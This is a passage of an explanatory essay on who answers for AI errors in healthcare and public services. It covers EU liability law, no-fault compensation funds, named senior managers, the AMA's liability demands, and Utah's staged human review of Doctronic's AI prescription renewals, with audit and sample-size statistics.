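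6. **Looking for concealment.** Investigators examine what the developer knew. If it had seen the same mistake in tests and left it out of its safety report, the people responsible could go to prison. If it had reported everything it was required to, they could not.

If a careless human driver had caused the crash, the cyclist would also get money from an insurer, and the driver might be prosecuted, but other drivers would go on making the same mistake. In this case, one order can correct thousands of cars.

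A hospital could use a similar scheme for mammograms. The AI's developer would answer for its accuracy and the hospital for monitoring it, while inspectors would examine missed cancers without trying to assign blame. The payment is the hardest part to copy, because an AI that misses a tumour fails to prevent harm from a disease the woman already had, rather than injuring her directly as a taxi does when it hits a cyclist.

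### Oversight and liability in the European Union

The EU regulates human oversight and compensation separately. Constantino's *Accountable AI* discusses the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers and users of AI. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

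Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight should suit the risk and the context. A hospital could argue that a team which monitors error rates every day and can switch the AI off meets the requirement better than a radiologist who approves images too fast to check them. Whether regulators and courts would agree is uncertain.

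The Article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even training didn't reliably protect doctors from an AI's wrong advice.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare decisions, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European hospital that removes its radiologists before then would still have to follow medical-device and data-protection law.

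The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December 2026, and these will cover products that go on sale after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

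A product is "defective" if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and it isn't clear how courts will apply this test to an AI that outperforms doctors. The husband of the woman whose tumour three radiologists could see on the old image could argue that nobody expects a screening system to miss something so obvious. The developer could reply that every reader misses some tumours and that its system misses fewer than the alternative. If the court accepts this reply, he gets nothing from the developer.

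The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't help someone like Catherine Taylor, who lost out on housing assistance. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped more people in her position by making it easier to prove that someone's carelessness with an AI had caused their loss. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 after deciding that member states and the Parliament were unlikely to agree. Each country's law therefore still governs claims that a hospital or an agency used an AI carelessly.

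### Paying victims without proving fault

Strict liability goes further than the directive if it makes a company pay for every harm of a certain kind, whether or not its product was defective. Such a rule is attractive because the company gains from every error it prevents. Suppose a developer could spend £3 million on a change that would prevent ten deaths, each of which would cost it £500,000. Under strict liability, the change would save it £2 million. Under negligence, the change would save it money only if a court would have found it careless not to make the change.

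But strict liability can discourage the use of a safer AI if it applies only to machines. In an earlier invented example, radiologists missed 100 fatal cancers, 20 of them through carelessness, while AI alone missed 80, two of them through carelessness. If each death that leads to a payment costs £500,000, the bills are as follows.

| Rule | Radiologists pay | AI alone pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence for both | £10 million | £1 million |
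| Negligence for radiologists, strict liability for AI | £10 million | £40 million |
| Payment for every fatal miss, whoever made it | £50 million | £40 million |

Under the second rule, a hospital that switched to the AI would save 20 lives and pay four times as much. Under the first, it would save money, but 78 of the 80 bereaved families would get nothing. Only the third rule ensures that every family is paid and makes the safer service cheaper. It is also the most expensive, and somebody would have to decide which missed cancers were fatal because of the delay.

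Compulsory insurance can cover claims when a small developer goes bankrupt before it can pay. It also spreads the cost of rare disasters. Insurers can encourage safety by charging less for systems with fewer errors, but they need good data to do this. One faulty update could also produce thousands of claims at once.

A no-fault fund can pay even if no company is liable. The best-known example compensates people injured by vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American vaccine market, and Congress feared shortages. It set up a National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which works roughly like this:

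1. A tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents goes into a trust fund.
2. An injured person makes a claim against the government in a special court, and usually has to do this before she can sue the manufacturer.
3. If her injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after the vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise she has to prove that it did.
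4. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

Vaccines and screening AI can both prevent far more harm than they cause and still harm a few people through no one's fault. A health service that reads two million mammograms a year could raise the £40 million in the table with a levy of £20 an image. It could have independent radiologists review the old image and presume that the AI was at fault if most of them marked the tumour.

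Claimants who rely on the vaccine programme give up the chance to see a manufacturer held to account in court, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled out all lawsuits over the design of covered vaccines. Every manufacturer pays the same tax on a dose, however often its vaccine injures people. A fund for AI would do more to prevent errors if the levy rose with a system's error rate. A separate complaints process like New Zealand's would let a patient accept compensation and still ask what went wrong.

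### Naming a senior manager

Since 2016, Britain's banks have had to name the people who answer for particular areas. After the financial crisis, senior bankers could often say that a failure was somebody else's responsibility. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her, but they have to show that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

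In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many people lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. One of them also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had accepted assurances he should have questioned and had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. He was fined even though he hadn't written the software or locked anyone out of an account himself.

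A hospital could name its medical director in the same way and make her responsible for testing the AI, monitoring its results and stopping it if they get worse. She would then have a strong reason to question the developer's claims. But if the hospital gave her the title without the budget or the power to stop the system, she would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over.

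### Who wants somebody else to pay

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for sharing responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). In November it asked for new laws. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the AMA wants physicians protected from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It also wants hospitals, insurers and others to be held responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular system. A separate AMA policy holds that an AI can't be licensed as a physician (American Medical Association).

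The request is reasonable where a doctor has no real control. The AMA's example is an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to check. But "used as intended" could cover too much. If a product is intended for a radiologist to approve 400 results an hour, she has used it as intended even when she misses a tumour that a glance would have revealed. A narrower law could protect her from liability only for errors she had no fair chance to catch.

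Other groups also want someone else to bear the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring their systems. AdvaMed, the medical device makers' trade group, wants regulators to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group has a reasonable point about what it can't control, and each stands to save money, but patients have the most to lose if all of them succeed.

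In Alabama, a patient died after a screening tool for heart abnormalities had been used, and the family sued. Bettelheim reports that the software's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a new law had also protected the doctor, the family might have had nobody to sue.

With AI alone, the developer couldn't point to a doctor who made the decision, but it might point to the hospital, which could point back. The patient would then have to pay lawyers and experts to work out which of them was at fault. Lawmakers can prevent this by naming one party that has to pay her first, as British law does with the insurer of a self-driving car, and letting the companies argue about the bill afterwards. They also need to stop a licence agreement from overriding her claim. The EU directive does this by forbidding companies to exclude their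 liability to an injured person by contract, though a developer could still argue that its product wasn't defective. (A developer can also accept responsibility voluntarily, as one has under a contract with Utah for an AI that renews prescriptions.)

### Whom citizens accept as the one who answers

People may want to hear from someone other than the company they can sue. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI had calculated their welfare payment and that staff at the social security bureau would confirm the amount. The researchers varied who would have to answer for mistakes (the AI itself, its developers, or the officials who operated it) and who would hold them to account (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three versions and rated how fair and acceptable the arrangement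 was and how much they trusted it.

Participants preferred that officials answer for the AI, and trusted that arrangement about 0.3 points more, on a seven-point scale, than one in which the developers answered for it. Having the AI answer for itself was least popular. Participants also preferred that citizens, rather than experts or political leaders, hold the responsible party to account.

This suggests that holding the developer liable may not satisfy people who want an answer from the public body they dealt with. A law could require the developer or its insurer to pay, and a named official to explain the decision and put it right. In a hospital, the official might be the medical director, who need not approve each case.

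The result is too weak to support much more than that. The differences were small, and nothing had gone wrong in the story, so participants weren't choosing whom to blame for a loss. The officials also confirmed each payment, which gave participants a reason to expect answers from them that was absent when AI decided alone. No version had the bureau answer as an organisation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing participants' low opinion of experts, that China's political system may also have influenced the responses.

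Other evidence suggests that public bodies can escape some blame by buying their AI from outside. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) found that citizens hold public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. But they held an organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. An agency that wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to outsource. The law could reduce this advantage by giving the agency the same duty to explain and correct its decisions whoever built the system.

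### When nobody was at fault

Even if all these laws work properly, there may be nobody who deserves to be punished for a victim's injury. Suppose the developer of the London taxi had tested it thoroughly, reported everything it found and had no way to foresee the mistake with the puddle. The insurer pays the cyclist, the inspector explains what happened, and the developer corrects every car. The government may also fine the developer without having to prove carelessness. But a fine without fault is closer to a fee than a punishment, and the shareholders who bear it did nothing wrong either.

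Imprisoning one of the developer's managers anyway would be open to the same objection as punishing General Yamashita for crimes he may not have known about. Requiring a human driver in each taxi wouldn't solve this, because a driver with half a second to react wouldn't deserve prison either.

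## Withdrawing human review in stages, with the developer answerable

Regulators have options between requiring a doctor to approve every decision and letting an AI work alone. They can have doctors check every case at first and fewer as the evidence improves, while holding the company behind the AI responsible for its errors throughout. Since January 2026, Utah has been testing this approach with Doctronic, whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions.

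A renewal costs the patient $4 and works like this:

1. She proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, such as one with a different dose.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and any recent changes in her health.
4. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor.

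The list of about 190 medicines includes allergy sprays, antidepressants and blood thinners, but not controlled drugs. The AI can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and it has to refer cases that are complex, fall outside clinical guidelines or involve conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists see that an AI issued the renewal.

### What the state agreed to

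The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, all the parties signed it in October 2025. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise renewals. Its licensing division promised not to enforce this rule against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

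The division also promised not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. To a patient, the doctor named on a prescription could therefore appear to be the person to blame for it, even if that doctor never considered it. The promise doesn't stop a patient from suing the doctor, and patients keep all their legal remedies against Doctronic.

Human review has three phases.

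| Phase | Renewals that a doctor reviews | When she reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives them |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of each month's renewals | Afterwards |

Two published accounts of these numbers differ from the signed agreement. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the first 250 requests are counted separately for each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, the 250 are patients counted across all medicines, and doctors review every renewal in phase two. But the state can amend the plan in writing, so it may have adopted a stricter count since.

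Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety as well as reach 250 patients before phase one can end, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the AI was prescribing with no doctor required, but in July doctors were still approving every renewal.

Phase two suits prescriptions better than it would suit driving, where a review the next morning would come too late to prevent a crash. A doctor who finds a prescription mistake the next morning can usually call the patient before the wrong pills have done much harm. A hospital could similarly call back a woman whose mammogram the AI had wrongly cleared.

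### The results and the dispute

Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 telehealth consultations. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson cited a match of more than 99% to reporters. But the consultations were for urgent care, not prescription renewals for long-term conditions, and the company's own scientists wrote the study. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

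In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. When the first doctor disagreed, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals, and the company now cites that figure as its rate of agreement.

Only disagreements went to a second doctor, so her opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If she had also checked the renewals the first doctor approved, and independently objected at the first doctor's rate of 9%, she would have questioned about eight more in every 100. The 91% is therefore the better estimate of how often one doctor agrees with the AI.

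Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious, or about nine in every 100 requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the AI to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary referral, but the reviews so far would then be of a more cautious system than the one in use.

In October 2026, the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The summary doesn't cover what happened to the rest. Some patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list or needed a doctor.

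Doctronic says nobody has suffered an adverse event. But in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If doctors reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, those 13 are more than 2% of the renewals reviewed. A safety concern is not necessarily a serious error. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements in the pilot's early months above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the figures for the state.

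In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after the launch, and they argued that a clinician must reassess the patient before every renewal. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told reporters that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. For example, blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still approving every renewal. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that Daniel Aaron, a law professor, wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards.

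The board describes how a careful doctor renews a prescription, but renewals aren't always done that carefully. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that doctors covering for a colleague often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Pharmacists in Utah may also give a 30-day emergency refill without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, so some patients might otherwise run out of medicine.

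But the memo acknowledges that these comparisons don't fully justify the pilot. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her, while the AI has only her answers and a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. A slower renewal can also do some good. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care.

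### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The AI may never make such errors, or it may make them occasionally and, by chance, none occurred in these cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually find the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*, and say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

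| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Highest likely error rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even a perfect record through Utah's first two phases could not rule out a rate of one serious error in every 420 renewals. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, doctors would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error. Utah completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that pace it would need more than 37 years to reach 30,000.

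These limits also assume that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 2.4% even after 250 reviews that find none.

An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate among the riskiest medicines. If 25 of the 1,250 renewals were for blood thinners and none of the 25 had an error, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 11%. This is a good reason to count 250 cases for each class of medicines, whatever the agreement requires. The state's list has at least nine classes, so counting each separately would take at least 2,250 reviews in phase one.

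The number of cases needed depends on how much harm an error could do and how often doctors make the same error. If doctors made a serious mistake in 0.5% of ordinary renewals, 1,250 clean cases would be good evidence that the AI was safer. Utah can't make that comparison, because the pilot doesn't measure how often doctors get ordinary renewals wrong. A regulator could let the AI renew allergy sprays without a doctor's approval after a few hundred clean cases, but require approval for blood thinners for much longer.

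### Why agreement with doctors is not accuracy

Suppose a woman takes pills for high blood pressure, and her kidneys have begun to fail without her knowing. The AI asks about her health, she says nothing has changed, and it recommends renewing her prescription. A doctor reads the same answers and agrees. Both are wrong because neither has seen the blood test that would have shown her kidneys were failing.

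The doctors in Utah judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. The state's memo lists what that information may lack, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, hospital discharge notes and new diagnoses the patient doesn't mention. The AI's referral rules have the same weakness. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic cites, Jaiswal and colleagues write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

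The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or provide a free video appointment, but recommended that Doctronic offer both and record why patients decline. This was partly because a strict rule would shut out people with no regular doctor. The office also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that needs blood tests, and the same memo proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

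The memo is stricter about riskier drugs, which puts human attention on the patients most likely to need it. It proposes taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list, and Utah has since removed a drug of that kind. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

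When the AI and a doctor disagree, the AI isn't always the one that is wrong. In Doctronic's study of 500 consultations, experts reviewed the cases where the two reached different diagnoses and preferred the AI's in 36% of them.

To measure accuracy, the state could take a random sample of requests and give two doctors each patient's full record without showing them the AI's answer. It could then follow the patients for three months and count those who went to hospital because of a medicine that someone should have stopped. The state could run the same test on ordinary renewals to compare doctors with the AI.

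### How random audits catch a sudden fault

Detecting a sudden failure takes far fewer audited cases than proving that an AI is very safe. Suppose a service issues 1,000 renewals a day and makes a serious error in 0.2% of them. Doctors audit 100 at random each day, so they find one error every five days on average. The service stops and investigates whenever they find three or more in a day, which would happen by chance less than once every two years.

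If a faulty update raises the error rate to 5%, the auditors will find about five errors a day. The chance that they set off the alarm is 88% on the first day and over 98% by the end of the second. Catching a fault this quickly would prevent most of the harm in the earlier example, where a bad update lasted a month.

A slower decline is harder to see. If the error rate only doubled to 0.4%, the same alarm would take about four months on average to go off. The service could notice sooner by also adding up the errors over several weeks and comparing the total with the number it expected.

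Utah's third phase would not work this well at the pilot's present size. The AI has completed fewer than 67 renewals a month, so a 10% sample would contain seven at most. Even if one renewal in 20 were seriously wrong, doctors would find no error in about 70% of samples that size. The agreement also provides for monthly reviews, so a fault could continue for weeks. A fixed minimum, such as 20 cases a day or every case if there are fewer, would protect a small service better than a percentage.

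Doctronic also uses a second AI to check every conversation, but it may miss the same errors as the first, especially if both lack the same laboratory results. Doctors should still review a random sample of the cases that the second AI has passed.

When an audit finds a fault, the service has to be able to return to the previous phase, which requires keeping doctors available to approve renewals. A company that dismisses all its reviewers to save money loses its best response to a fault.

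### What a developer can offer

A developer that wants its AI to work without a human approving each case can accept liability for the results. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease described earlier, has accepted liability for the test's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. A clinic that uses the test then doesn't have to answer for a reading that none of its staff made.

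Doctronic has made itself only partly answerable for its AI. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for the AI. But the state found that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, nearly every patient would be limited to $200.

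In May the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The article by Jaiswal and colleagues, published at the end of August, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, says courts have not settled who is liable in such cases, mainly because hardly anyone has sued. A patient harmed now might have to pay for the lawsuit that settles the question. A developer could spare her that expense by promising in its terms to pay for harm from wrong renewals.

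A developer's acceptance of liability does little for a patient who can't prove what happened. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review, but it exempts the AI from the usual duty to give each patient her medical record. A useful record would show what the patient told the AI, what the pharmacy database contained, which software version she used and why it approved the renewal. She should be able to get a copy without suing.

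Developers can also publish their errors. Doctronic publicised its 97% agreement rate, but the public learned how few requests the AI had completed only after journalists obtained the data. Developers could publish a monthly table of requests, renewals, referrals and confirmed errors for each class of medicine. Other states considering the same system could then add their results to Utah's, which would make rare errors easier to find.

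Patients should be able to appeal to a human quickly and for free. Doctronic's ordinary video appointments cost $39, so a patient who had to pay that much to challenge a $4 decision might not bother. Someone inside the company also has to receive the complaints and audit results. If the company names an executive for this, she needs the power to restore doctors' review of every case the same day, without asking the people responsible for sales.

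These commitments have to grow with the service. Mello considers most of the medicines in the pilot low-risk but warns that one approval can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI. Utah has since allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. In October it approved an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). A good record on renewals is weak evidence about first prescriptions, because a first prescription depends on a diagnosis that no doctor has yet made.

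### The usage policies of AI companies

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models usually make their customers responsible for human review. Under a usage policy that took effect in September 2025, a business that uses Anthropic's models to advise consumers on matters such as health, law or finance must have a qualified professional review the output before consumers receive it. The business must also disclose that it uses AI, and it is responsible for the accuracy of what it provides. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in medicine, credit, essential government services and other sensitive areas without human review.

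The two policies lead to different results when applied to Utah's phases. A service built on Anthropic's models could follow phase one, but phase two would break Anthropic's rule because the doctor reviews the prescription only after the pharmacy has it. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether a human must review every decision and whether the review must happen beforehand, so a customer could argue that phase two complies, and perhaps even the sampling in phase three.

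Both policies protect users from a business that would otherwise put an untested chatbot in charge of their treatment. Giving the customer this duty also makes sense because a clinic knows its patients and can test the system on them, while the model's maker may not know which medicines are involved.

But neither policy requires the review to improve the results, so a clinic could arguably comply with hurried sign-off that shifts blame to a doctor without protecting patients. Anthropic's rule could also keep a reviewer in place despite good evidence that she made the results worse. The policies would protect users better if they exempted systems that had passed an independent comparison and otherwise required proof that the review was useful. The model's maker could also warn customers before changing a model, so that they could have doctors review every case again until they had tested the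 new version.

### Warning signs

A reviewer who approves everything may be working with an excellent AI, or she may have stopped reading. If the AI makes a serious error in 2% of cases, the chance that 250 cases in a row contain none is less than 1%, so 250 straight approvals would suggest she is missing errors. If it errs in 0.1% of cases, the chance is 78%, and the same record means little. The service can test her by adding requests with known errors to her queue, as a hospital could with old mammograms. If she misses them, she needs fewer cases and more time. If she still misses them, the service should stop counting her approvals as evidence of safety and return to an earlier phase with other reviewers. Utah's doctors initially questioned 9% of the AI's recommended renewals, so they were at least not approving everything.

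When nobody appeals, patients may be satisfied, or they may not know that they can appeal. The service could telephone a random sample of patients whom the AI turned down and ask whether they knew how to reach a doctor. It should also compare appeals with its audits. If the audits imply 100 wrong decisions a month and only two patients appeal, the appeal process is missing almost all the errors. Appeals are especially unlikely to reveal wrong approvals, because a patient who gets the pills she asked for has no reason to object. The service therefore has to contact her when an audit finds a mistake.

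Gaps in an insurance policy may go unnoticed until someone makes a claim. The policy might exclude software faults or information that the patient left out, which are two of the most likely causes of harm. It might also cap the total payment for harm from a single cause. If one faulty update injured 200 people and the cap was $2 million, they would get an average of $10,000 each. Before ending doctors' approval for any group of medicines, the regulator could describe a likely case to the insurer and ask it to confirm in writing whether the policy would pay. For example, a patient on a blood thinner might not mention her ulcer and then bleed. If the policy wouldn't pay, the developer should buy better cover or set aside its own money, and doctors should keep approving those renewals until it does.
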